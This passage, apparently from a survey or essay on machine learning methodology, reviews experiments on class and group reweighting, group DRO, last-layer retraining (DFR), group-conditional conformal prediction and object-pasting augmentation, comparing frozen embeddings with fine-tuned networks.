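Xu and colleagues were explaining an earlier finding from Byrd and Lipton's *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019). Byrd and Lipton trained small networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They tried 17 class weightings, from 256:1 in favor of one class to 256:1 in favor of the other, and trained networks for 1,000 epochs with nine seeds per weighting. Early in training, the class weighting strongly affected the share of test images that the networks labeled as dogs. By the end, most weightings gave about the same share as no weighting.

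The networks also came to label individual images similarly. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of the seeds within a single weighting. These figures aren't quite comparable, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over the nine seeds before comparing weightings, which removes some random disagreement. Even so, varying the relative weights over a 65,000-fold range seems to have mattered about as little as changing the seed.

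Their one test of fine-tuning used BERT, a pretrained language model, on the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The effect of the weights faded there too, but the predictions took over 100 epochs to settle under the more extreme weightings. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so in ordinary use the weights would still have had a clear effect when training stopped.

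Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) examined that early period in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, with 100 images each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Ordinary training separated the two common digits from each other by step 40 but did not separate the two rare ones until step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class frequency, the network learned all the distinctions by about step 70. They also analyzed a simplified model in which every training embedding can move freely, an extreme version of fine-tuning. With a 10:1 imbalance, this model takes 3.2 times as long to learn the slowest distinction as the fastest. Suitable weights cut that ratio to about 1.1, but the model reaches the same final fit with or without them.

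Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss, restored some of the effect of importance weighting. The two-embedding example shows why. As training continues without importance weights, b levels off at 1.10 while a keeps growing. A penalty that held a at 2 would keep the boundary at −0.55 however long training ran. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not limit the size of the weights, and it did not restore the effect. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, restored some of it, but Byrd and Lipton could not determine why.

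Unlike weighting, removing examples had a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the networks labeled more test images as the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. This fits the theory, because the maximum-margin boundary depends on where the training examples are, so discarding some can move it.

### Group DRO with and without strong regularization

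Sagawa and colleagues found much the same problem with group DRO. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair in celebrity portraits and few of the blond people are men. They also fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In MultiNLI, words like "never" are spuriously correlated with contradiction. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, and E is the robustness effect of group DRO.

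| Training | Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | +16.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 0.0 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | +0.7 |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3 | 84.6 | +63.3 |
| Strong L2 penalty | CelebA | 37.8 | 86.7 | +48.9 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7 | 86.0 | +79.3 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 25.0 | 88.3 | +63.3 |
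| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 66.0 | 77.7 | +11.7 |

Standard training ran for 20 to 300 epochs, depending on the dataset, and both methods reached at least 99% accuracy on every training group. A model with almost no loss on any example is nearly optimal for both objectives, so group DRO had little left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly here, which is accurate for CelebA and MultiNLI, but group DRO was 16.9 points ahead on Waterbirds, possibly because a model with perfect training accuracy can still have some loss, and its decision boundary can keep moving long after the last training error disappears.

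The strong penalty was 10,000 times the default on Waterbirds and 1,000 times the default on CelebA. Early stopping ended training after one epoch for the image models and three for BERT. Both methods prevented a perfect fit to the training data, so the models had to misclassify some examples, and the objective determined which ones. Under the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM correctly classified only 35.7% of its worst training group, while group DRO correctly classified 97.5%.

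The largest effects in the table are partly due to ERM's collapse. Nobody would choose an ERM model with 6.7% worst-group accuracy. Early-stopped group DRO beats that model by 79 points on Waterbirds, but it beats the best ERM result there by only 26. Sagawa and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, choosing the penalty and stopping epoch separately for each method using validation data. On Waterbirds, ERM scored 63.7%, fixed group weights 88.0% and group DRO 91.4%. On CelebA the scores were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Fixed weights can evidently work very well under fine-tuning if training stops early enough or the penalty is strong enough. On MultiNLI, however, they did slightly worse than ERM (64.8% against 66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%.

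A stronger penalty gave BERT similar or worse worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI. However, *STaR-DRO* (2026) reports that a stronger penalty helped a newer group-reweighting method on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a much larger language model. It lowered the validation loss of every group and narrowed the range of losses across groups from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29.

### Frozen heads can fit perfectly too

Example weights can lose their effect even when the encoder is frozen. A linear head with 2,048 coefficients and an intercept can fit any labeling of up to 2,049 examples if their embeddings are affinely independent. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) makes the same point about data with many more dimensions than examples. A group-balanced subset of the Waterbirds training set has at most 4 × 56 = 224 images, so a ResNet-50 head could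 almost certainly separate the classes. Without a regularization penalty, any further weighting of those images would eventually stop affecting the classifier, as it does in a large network.

Weighting can also become less effective before the data are separable. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derived the weight that equalizes the two classes' error rates for a linear head trained with squared error on bell-shaped clusters. Let r be the number of embedding dimensions divided by the number of training examples. If the rare class makes up 10% of the data, their formula gives

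w = 9 + 8r/(0.2 − r).

With very many examples, r is close to zero and the usual weight of nine is right. At r = 0.1 the weight should be 17, and from r = 0.2 upward no weight is large enough. But the relevant number of dimensions may be much smaller than the length of the embedding. In the paper's tests on fine-tuned image networks, two or three dimensions accounted for 99% of the variation in the embeddings.

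Heads on frozen embeddings may not train long enough to reach the maximum-margin solution. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025), heads trained on fixed features without a penalty had still not converged to that solution after ten times the usual number of steps. The result in the frozen setup can therefore also depend on when training stops.

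These complications make it easy to mistake an effect of regularization for an effect of the setup. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network in all their CelebA experiments, and group DRO's effect rose from 0 to 48.9 points when they used a stronger penalty and a lower learning rate. A study that compared a penalized head on frozen embeddings with a network fine-tuned until its loss approached zero could therefore find a difference of tens of points that had little to do with freezing the encoder.

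A comparison of reweighting methods should therefore report four things for each setup:

- The training loss of each group at the end of training, calculated without the weights. Accuracy is not enough, because it can reach 100% long before the weights stop mattering.
- Whether the model can separate the training data. For frozen embeddings, fitting one head without a penalty is a cheap test.
- The type and strength of regularization, and whether the researchers tuned it separately for the baseline and the method.
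- The stopping rule, including the data used to choose it. Test scores from several points in training are better still, because they distinguish an effect that faded from one that was never there.

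## Group DRO before and after the last layer is refitted

Refitting every network's head on the same balanced data can show whether group DRO's gains come from the encoder or the head. Izmailov and colleagues used the DFR procedure of Kirichenko and colleagues to run this check on networks trained with ERM and group DRO.

### How DFR refits the head

DFR grew out of an observation about Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with ERM and measured 73.8% worst-group accuracy on the usual test images. When they replaced every background with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%, so ERM had learned to recognize the birds almost as well, and the trouble was that the background also had a large influence on the class score. DFR therefore keeps the features and replaces the head:

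1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary training set. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the head and freeze the encoder.
3. Compute the embeddings of held-out examples, and rescale each of their coordinates to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
4. Build a balanced set by keeping every example of the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the others. The Waterbirds validation set has groups of 467, 466, 133 and 133 images, so a balanced set has 4 × 133 = 532.
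5. Fit logistic regression to the balanced set.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 ten times with different random draws, and average the ten sets of weights. For linear heads this is the same as averaging the scores.

With two classes, coded as y = +1 and y = −1, step 5 minimizes

(1/n) Σ ln(1 + e^(−yᵢ(v · zᵢ + b))) + λ Σ |vⱼ|

where zᵢ is the rescaled embedding of example i. The second term is an L1 penalty, which sets many of the weights to exactly zero. To choose its strength λ, the researchers fit heads to half of the validation set and compare their worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then fit the final heads using all of it.

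The penalty matters because a ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 coordinates and the balanced set has only 532 images. Without the penalty, DFR's worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Averaging three fits also helped on CelebA, reaching 88.6% compared with 85% for a single fit.

### Six datasets with the same refit

Izmailov and colleagues used Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and three other datasets, CivilComments, FMoW and CXR-14. CivilComments contains online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, and the toxic ones more often mention a group such as women or Muslims. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 types of building and land use, and its groups are five world regions. CXR-14 contains chest X-rays, and the task is to detect a collapsed lung. Most of the positive images show a chest drain, which treats the condition, so a network can score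 well by detecting the drain.

They trained networks with ERM, with group DRO, and with two simpler methods, one that samples every class equally often and one that samples every group equally often. They tuned only group DRO for worst-group accuracy and ran the other three methods with default settings. For group DRO, they searched over the learning rate, the L2 penalty and an adjustment that adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, and kept the combination with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. They also stopped its training early by the same criterion.

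The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, with early-stopped group DRO as the comparison method. Group DRO can't be used on CXR-14 because its training images have no group labels, so that row uses equal sampling of classes instead. The scores in that row are AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. "Gap" is the comparison method's score minus ERM's.

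| Dataset | ERM | ERM, refitted | Comparison method | Comparison method, refitted | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.8 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 90.0 | +21.8 | −1.1 |
| CelebA | 44.0 | 89.4 | 90.6 | 91.1 | +46.6 | +1.7 |
| FMoW | 31.4 | 41.6 | 33.1 | 42.5 | +1.7 | +0.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.5 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 73.3 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| CivilComments | 61.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 77.3 | +19.4 | −1.5 |
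| CXR-14 (AUC) | 68.8 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 72.5 | +2.5 | +0.9 |

After the last layer was refitted, gaps of 20 to 45 points shrank to less than two. The two sampling methods showed the same pattern, and no method beat ERM by more than 1 to 2 points on any dataset after refitting.

The arithmetic behind the inference is short:

gap before = gap after + (ERM's gain from refitting − the other method's gain from refitting)

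On Waterbirds this is 21.8 = −1.1 + (22.3 + 0.6). The gap after refitting, −1.1 points, estimates what group DRO's features contribute, and the remaining 22.9 points come from the head. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO works mainly by weighting the features better. Their best group DRO runs support this conclusion, since refitting improved them only on FMoW, where the validation images come from later years than the training images and a new head can adapt to the change.

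Group DRO runs without early stopping also fit this account. On CelebA, their worst-group accuracy had dropped to 66.3%, and refitting the last layer raised it to 90.4%. Long training had evidently harmed the last layer's weighting of features but left the useful features in place. A strong L2 penalty, which group DRO needs to work well under long training, also did not improve the features on most datasets. On MultiNLI, ERM with the strongest penalties lost most of its refitted accuracy.

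### Testing the premises

The inference is valid only if the refitted head is about as good as the features allow, which DFR does not guarantee. On CivilComments, DFR replaced group DRO's head with one that scored 3.1 points lower, so 77.3% understates the score those features allow. Using the better of the two heads for each network gives a fairer estimate. Group DRO then leads ERM by 1.6 points on CivilComments instead of trailing by 1.5, but its largest lead on any dataset is still only 1.7 points, so the main conclusion holds.

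The unequal tuning mostly strengthens the conclusion, because group DRO was tuned with a search and its features were still no better. However, the search selected runs by the accuracy of the complete network, so it could have passed over a run with better features but a worse head. Most of the figures are also based on only three runs, and the paper gives no error bars for group DRO on FMoW, MultiNLI or CivilComments. The results can rule out a large feature advantage on these datasets, but not an advantage of a point or two.

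Refitting also uses new data and group labels. The Waterbirds training set has 56 waterbirds on land, and the validation set adds 133. Both refitted networks get the same new data, so the comparison between them is fair. Ordinary group DRO is trained without the added data, so the table's 91.1% for refitted ERM and 90.6% for ordinary group DRO don't show that ERM is better.

Kirichenko and colleagues ran two versions of DFR that use only the training set to fit the model. In one, they refitted the head on a balanced subset of the images the encoder had already seen. In the other, they trained the encoder without the minority groups and used those groups only for the head.

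| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Head refitted on training data | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| Same, minority groups kept from the encoder | 89.9 | 89.0 | 73.0 | 66.5 |
| Head refitted on validation data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

(The CivilComments figures use a finer division into groups than the previous table, so they are lower.)

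On Waterbirds and CelebA, refitting the last layer on examples the encoder had trained on gave over 80% of the gain from refitting on validation data. On CivilComments it gave 17%. The researchers explain the shortfall by a difference between the embeddings of minority examples the encoder trained on and those of new minority examples, so a last layer fitted to the former faces a distribution shift at test time. Excluding the minority groups from encoder training removes this problem. With that change, refitting matched group DRO given the same data on CelebA but trailed it by 1.5 to 4.7 points on the other three datasets.

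Logistic regression measures only what a weighted sum of the features can predict. Two encoders could hold the same information about a bird, one in a form that a linear head can use and the other in a form that needs another layer. This is the right measure for choosing between linear heads, but equal refitted scores don't mean that the features are the same, or that either encoder has dropped the background. Izmailov and colleagues also fitted heads to predict the spurious feature. On MultiNLI, these heads predicted the presence of negation words from BERT's embeddings more accurately after ordinary training than before it, with worst-group accuracy rising from 69.9% to 83.6%.

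### Why this does not make general-purpose embeddings sufficient

All these comparisons used an encoder already trained on the task, so they do not show that general-purpose embeddings would be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by fitting DFR heads to a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with and without ERM fine-tuning. As another baseline, they fine-tuned the whole pretrained network on the balanced validation data.

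| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained encoder, frozen, with a DFR head | 88.7 | 73.1 |
| Pretrained encoder, fully fine-tuned on balanced data | 89.3 | 84.4 |
| Encoder fine-tuned with ERM, then frozen, with a DFR head | 92.9 | 88.3 |

Full fine-tuning on the balanced data barely beat the frozen encoder on Waterbirds, but beat it by 11.3 points on CelebA. ERM fine-tuning followed by DFR did best on both datasets, with the help of a much larger unbalanced training set.

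Pretraining and task training contributed very different amounts on the two datasets. On CelebA, DFR reached 85.0% with a network trained from random weights, well above the 73.1% from the encoder that was only pretrained. On Waterbirds, DFR with a network trained from random weights reached 53.9%, probably because 4,795 images are too few to learn good features without pretraining.

The difference is larger for text. When Izmailov and colleagues fitted DFR heads to BERT on MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was 37.4% before fine-tuning and 73.8% after. The task has three classes, so 37.4% is not far above guessing. With DeBERTa-Large, a larger and newer language model, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 84.8%. A researcher who tested group DRO only on frozen BERT embeddings would be working with features that contain little information about the label, so a null result would be weak evidence about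 group DRO in a fine-tuned model.

These experiments also don't show how group DRO differs between the two setups, because none of them trained a group DRO head on frozen features. DFR produces a good head by a different method. With a suitable penalty, group DRO on the frozen features of an ERM-trained network would probably do about as well as DFR, but this is only a prediction.

The encoder mattered more than the training method. With ERM and refitting, a ConvNeXt Large reached 97.2% on Waterbirds, about six points above the ResNet-50, and a ConvNeXt Small reached 50.6% on FMoW, nine points above it. Across dozens of models on each image dataset, worst-group accuracy after refitting rose roughly in line with in-distribution accuracy, except on the X-rays.

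### Does refitting remove the shortcut?

A model may score better on its worst group and still rely on the spurious feature. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. In the original data, nearly half of the benign cases have colored patches stuck to the skin and no malignant case does. The researchers pasted patches onto some malignant validation and test images to create the missing group. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five seeds.

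| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one on which ERM is least accurate. DFR raised accuracy on that group by 21.5 points, but a different group was worst after refitting. Under the usual definition, the lowest accuracy over all groups, worst-group accuracy rose 13.3 points, from 64.4% to 77.7%.

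Even that gain seems to come more from trading benign accuracy for malignant accuracy than from using the features better. Among images without patches, the average of the two accuracies rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. The training set has over seven benign images for every malignant one. The balanced set has equal numbers, so a head refitted on it will classify more lesions as malignant. Shifting the decision threshold of the original head would have a similar effect.

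To see what the new head used, the researchers mapped which parts of each image activated it. In some images the activation had shifted from the patch to the lesion, but in others the patch still contributed. They traced the patch's remaining contribution to embedding coordinates that respond to the patch when there is one and to the lesion when there isn't. A linear head can change the weight on such a coordinate, but it cannot keep the lesion response and remove the patch response unless other coordinates happen to cancel the patch response. DFR had set 96% of the weights to zero but kept some of these mixed coordinates.

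The maps are selected examples, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that such maps may be inaccurate. In the balanced data, the patches on malignant images are all pasted, while those on benign images are real. If the two look different, the new head could have learned that a pasted patch means cancer, which would help explain the jump from 65.0% to 98.6%. The experiment is still a good reason to report every group's accuracy after refitting. It does not show whether group DRO would have learned better features, because Le and colleagues did not train a network with it.

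ERM sometimes does not learn the needed feature well. Kirichenko and colleagues colored handwritten digits so that color predicted the label, and varied how reliably it did. When color predicted the label correctly 95% of the time, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%, close to the 94.5% of a network trained without the correlation. When color always predicted the label, DFR reached 77.3%. In a harder test, each image had a simple digit above a photograph of a car or truck, and the digit always predicted the label. No linear head could recover the features that identify the vehicle well in that test.

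Such features may still exist in earlier layers, where refitting only the last layer would miss them. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) argues that training can discard robust features before they reach the last layer, and proposes using balanced data to select features from all layers.

### How much group information refitting needs

The group labels that DFR needs can be expensive or impossible to get. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) tests heads refitted on data with balanced classes but unbalanced groups. It also proposes SELF, which fine-tunes the head on held-out examples where the ERM network's predictions differ from those of an earlier checkpoint. The worst group is overrepresented among these examples. SELF needs class labels only for these examples, less than 3% of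 the held-out set, but it still uses a small set of group labels to choose its settings.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM with balanced classes | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| Head refitted with balanced classes | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| SELF | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| DFR | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

Balancing the classes was enough to match DFR on Waterbirds. Each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water in that dataset's validation set, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. On CelebA, however, blond men make up only 6% of the blond people in the validation set, and the class-balanced head scored 13 points below DFR.

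LaBonte and colleagues split the training set in two, trained a network on one part, and refitted its last layer on the other with balanced classes. This improved worst-group accuracy by up to 17% over class-balanced ERM on all the data, which was surprising because both parts had the same group imbalance. They called the result a "free lunch" and could not explain it.

In December 2025, Hill and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, returned to the question. Their measurements did not support their first hypothesis, that training squeezes the embeddings of each class toward a single point dominated by the majority groups and that held-out embeddings escape this. The squeezing did not happen in training runs of normal length, or even in runs more than three times as long.

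They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples within each class from 0.05 to 1, separately for the network's training data and the head's, while holding the amount of data in each stage constant. The comparison networks, trained with ERM alone, were also given the held-out data. Refitting gave significant gains only when the head's data was more balanced than the network's, and it did harm when the head's data was less balanced. On the ordinary datasets, with equal imbalance in both stages and no class balancing, refitting never clearly beat ERM.

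The "free lunch" came largely from weak baselines. The earlier study balanced classes during ERM by sampling rare-class examples more often, which lowers worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments, and refitting the last layer recovered the lost accuracy. On Waterbirds, the study refitted the last layer on validation images, which are better balanced than the training images. This fits the group DRO finding, because refitting on balanced data and giving the worst group more weight both correct the last layer.

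How a researcher balances the data can matter as much as whether they do. DFR uses subsetting, which discards examples until the groups are equal in size. On CelebA this leaves 728 of the 19,867 validation images. The alternatives, sampling small groups more often or giving them larger weights in the loss, keep all the data. But Hill and colleagues found that subsetting consistently gave the best DFR results on CelebA, however they had balanced the network's own training. Kirichenko and colleagues had found a similar difference on CelebA, where DFR scored 88.3% and a head trained by sampling the groups of the same validation set equally often scored 67.7%.

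LaBonte and colleagues' DFR results complicate this, because they also sampled groups equally often and reached 87.0% on CelebA. They trained their heads with an L2 penalty, while Hill and colleagues used none. An unpenalized head can lose the effect of balanced sampling as it trains. The two versions of equal sampling differed by 20 points on CelebA, more than ten times the largest gap that remained between group DRO and ERM after refitting. Comparing encoders this way therefore requires the same balancing, penalty and stopping rule for every head.

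## Two studies of 2026 in which the effect held in both setups

Two studies from November 2026 tested their interventions on both frozen embeddings and fine-tuned networks, and the main result of each held in both setups. Octadion and colleagues studied a way of adjusting a classifier's output with a mathematical guarantee for any model, so some of the agreement between setups was certain in advance. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) pasted extra objects into training images, and no theorem guaranteed that this would work in either setup.

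### Prediction sets and coverage

A classifier can express uncertainty by returning a set of labels instead of a single one. Coverage is the share of images whose set contains the correct label. Conformal prediction chooses the sets so that coverage reaches a target, which was 90% in this study. It needs n labeled examples that the classifier did not train on, called the calibration set:

1. Give each calibration example a score that is higher when the model favors the correct label less. One minus the label's probability is a simple choice.
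2. Sort the scores and use the one in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
3. For a new image, include every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, the score of its correct label is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 gaps around the n sorted calibration scores. With 66 calibration examples, the threshold is the 61st smallest score and the expected coverage is 61/67, or 91%. This coverage does not depend on the encoder, the head or their accuracy, although a worse model needs larger prediction sets to reach it.

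This guarantee is an average over all images. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that it can hold even when every error falls in one group. Octadion and colleagues found something close to this with an ERM head on frozen CLIP embeddings of Waterbirds. The sets contained the right label for 89% of all test images but for only 51% of waterbirds on land. Those birds made up 2.5% of the calibration set, so if c is the coverage of everything else, an overall coverage of exactly 90% requires

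0.025 × 0.509 + 0.975 × c = 0.90

which gives c = 0.910. One extra point of coverage on the other images makes up for a small group that is 39 points short.

The remedy is to calculate a separate threshold for each group from that group's calibration examples. For a photograph with a land background, the label "waterbird" then has to meet the threshold for waterbirds on land, and the label "landbird" has to meet the threshold for landbirds on land. The procedure requires the background of each photograph, but not its correct label.

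### Five heads on four frozen encoders

The frozen experiments compared five methods on Waterbirds and CelebA: ERM, DFR, group DRO applied to the head alone, a head fitted to one group-balanced subset of the training data, and automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which gives more weight to examples that an ERM model gets wrong. The table shows worst-group coverage in percent for ERM, and the spread, which is the difference between the highest and lowest worst-group coverage among the methods. The scores are those of adaptive prediction sets, which add up the label probabilities from the most likely label down to the one in question.

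| Dataset and encoder | ERM, shared threshold | ERM, per-group thresholds | Spread, shared | Spread, per-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 56.4 | 87.0 | 29.0 | 0.8 |
| Waterbirds, CLIP | 50.9 | 85.4 | 35.8 | 2.4 |
| Waterbirds, DINOv2 | 81.8 | 88.1 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 64.7 | 86.5 | 21.7 | 0.7 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 82.1 | 88.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |
| CelebA, CLIP | 82.2 | 88.6 | 5.9 | 0.3 |
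| CelebA, DINOv2 | 81.3 | 88.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| CelebA, ViT-B/16 | 80.4 | 88.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The choice of training method changed worst-group coverage by up to 35.8 points with a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with per-group thresholds. These spreads exclude runs whose worst-group accuracy fell below a preset floor, including ERM in the last two rows. When the researchers put the excluded methods back, the largest spread with per-group thresholds rose only to 2.7 points.

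Worst-group coverage stays below 90% even with per-group thresholds, mostly because it is the lowest of four noisy numbers. When a threshold is based on 66 examples, coverage has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points across calibration samples. In a simulation of a perfectly valid procedure with the same group sizes, the lowest of the four averaged 87.0% on Waterbirds, compared with the 86.6% the researchers observed. They had specified beforehand that every method should come within two points of the target, but only one of the eight rows did.

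Octadion and colleagues conclude that worst-group coverage depends far more on the thresholds than on training. Their results on frozen embeddings also show that a good head can improve coverage nearly as much as per-group thresholds do. On CLIP embeddings of Waterbirds, DFR with a shared threshold reached 85.0% worst-group coverage, almost the same as ERM with per-group thresholds.

Per-group thresholds make the prediction sets larger for some groups. In the same CLIP experiment with ERM, the worst group's average set grew from 1.08 to 1.28 labels, and a two-label set is always right because there are only two classes. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) shows that estimating a separate threshold for each group can add to the disparity between groups. Robust training tended to make the worst group's sets smaller when thresholds were per-group, but Octadion and colleagues measured this only with frozen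 encoders.

### Checking that fine-tuning changed the model

For the fine-tuning study, they trained a ResNet-50 with ERM, with group DRO, and with reweighting, which here meant sampling every group equally often. They used five seeds on Waterbirds and three on CelebA. They then trained a plain ERM head on each encoder, so the differences in the table come from the encoders.

| Dataset and objective | Worst-group accuracy | Coverage, shared threshold | Coverage, per-group thresholds |
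|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ERM | 51.6 | 56.8 | 86.5 |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 73.8 | 73.3 | 86.1 |
| Waterbirds, reweighting | 46.6 | 48.5 | 86.4 |
| CelebA, ERM | 39.6 | 80.5 | 88.2 |
| CelebA, group DRO | 47.0 | 82.4 | 88.1 |
| CelebA, reweighting | 36.4 | 80.6 | 88.1 |

On Waterbirds, the spread was 24.9 points with a shared threshold and 0.4 with per-group thresholds. The fair comparison is with the frozen ResNet-50, whose spreads were 29.0 and 0.8, not with CLIP's 35.8 points.

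A spread of 0.4 points would mean little if the three encoders were practically the same. Psychologists guard against this problem with a manipulation check, which tests whether the treatment did what it was meant to do. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, a meta-analysis of experiments on moral judgment, explains that a treatment with no effect on the outcome may be irrelevant to it or may have failed to change anything. Of the 109 effect sizes in that analysis, 51 came from studies that reported no check.

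Octadion and colleagues used worst-group accuracy to check that the encoders differed in a way that mattered for the task. On Waterbirds, group DRO raised it by 22.2 points, yet per-group coverage barely moved. The group DRO runs also used a different optimizer from the ERM runs and twice as many epochs, so the gain can't be attributed to group DRO alone, but the check only requires that the encoder changed. CelebA is a much weaker test, because group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by only 7.4 points and the spread with a shared threshold was only 1.9 points, which left little for per-group thresholds to even out.

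The near-zero spreads in both setups follow largely from the guarantee, as the researchers acknowledge. If fine-tuned networks had shown a large spread with per-group thresholds, the most likely explanations would have been a programming error or very small calibration sets. The experiments were more informative about how badly a shared threshold fails and how much better training helps. Under fine-tuning, group DRO raised shared-threshold coverage on Waterbirds by 16.5 points, while switching ERM to per-group thresholds raised coverage by 29.7 points. But every fine-tuned encoder had a plain ERM head, and a DFR head might have closed much of that gap, as it did on the frozen CLIP embeddings.

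The fine-tuning evidence is also much narrower because it covers only the ResNet-50, the one encoder whose frozen version had already been trained on the task. The three general-purpose encoders, including CLIP, which produced the largest spread, were tested only in frozen form.

### Objects in unusual company

Gairola and colleagues asked whether image models recognize an object less reliably when it appears next to things it rarely appears with, such as a toaster beside a giraffe. They measured how typical each pair of object classes is in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, using normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

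NPMI = ln[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / (−ln p(i, j))

Here p(i) is the share of images that contain class i, and p(i, j) is the share that contain both i and j. NPMI is 1 if the two classes always appear together, 0 if they appear together as often as chance predicts, and −1 in the limit where they never do. For two classes that each appear in 10% of images and appear together in 5%, NPMI is ln 5 / ln 20, or 0.54.

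Real photographs of very unlikely pairs are scarce, so the researchers generated 5,523 test scenes with a text-to-image model. They call this collection STRANGE-Bench. Each scene has a main object with up to five companions, which are either all typical or all atypical for it. The main results average over scenes with zero to four companions. (Scenes with no companion differ in their background.)

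Faulty images do not seem to explain the models' difficulty. In an early version of the collection, people listed the main object in 98.3% of scenes where it was alone and in 97.3% of scenes where it appeared with objects that never accompany it in COCO. A fine-tuned classifier fell from 98.0% to 67.0% on the same images.

The study compared ordinary training with three ways of pasting objects into the training images:

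- Simple Copy-Paste, from *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation* (2020), copies objects from one training photograph into another.
- XPaste, from *X-Paste* (2022), adds objects made by a text-to-image model.
- XPaste with Anchor-Atypicality Sampling (AAS), the researchers' own method, favors atypical objects. It chooses a class with probability proportional to exp(3.5A), where A is (1 − NPMI)/2, or 1 if the class never appears with the largest object in the image. A class that never appears with that object is about eight times as likely to be pasted as one with an NPMI of 0.2.

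Both setups used DINOv3 ViT-B/16, an encoder pretrained on about 1.7 billion unlabeled images. The model had to identify which of 80 classes were in each image. The score is F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the labels the model reported correctly, FP those it reported wrongly, and FN those it missed. The gap is F1 on typical scenes minus F1 on atypical ones.

| Training | Frozen: typical | Frozen: atypical | Frozen: gap | Fine-tuned: typical | Fine-tuned: atypical | Fine-tuned: gap |
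|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.5 | 39.6 | 23.9 | 89.7 | 67.5 | 22.2 |
| Simple Copy-Paste | 66.7 | 57.5 | 9.2 | 91.4 | 87.1 | 4.3 |
| XPaste | 75.4 | 67.3 | 8.1 | 93.8 | 94.4 | −0.7 |
| XPaste with AAS | 74.1 | 68.1 | 6.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | −0.8 |

All three pasting methods reduced the gap in both setups, from 23.9 points to between 6.0 and 9.2 on frozen embeddings, and from 22.2 points to 4.3 or less under fine-tuning. The methods also ranked in the same order in both setups.

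### Direction, order and size

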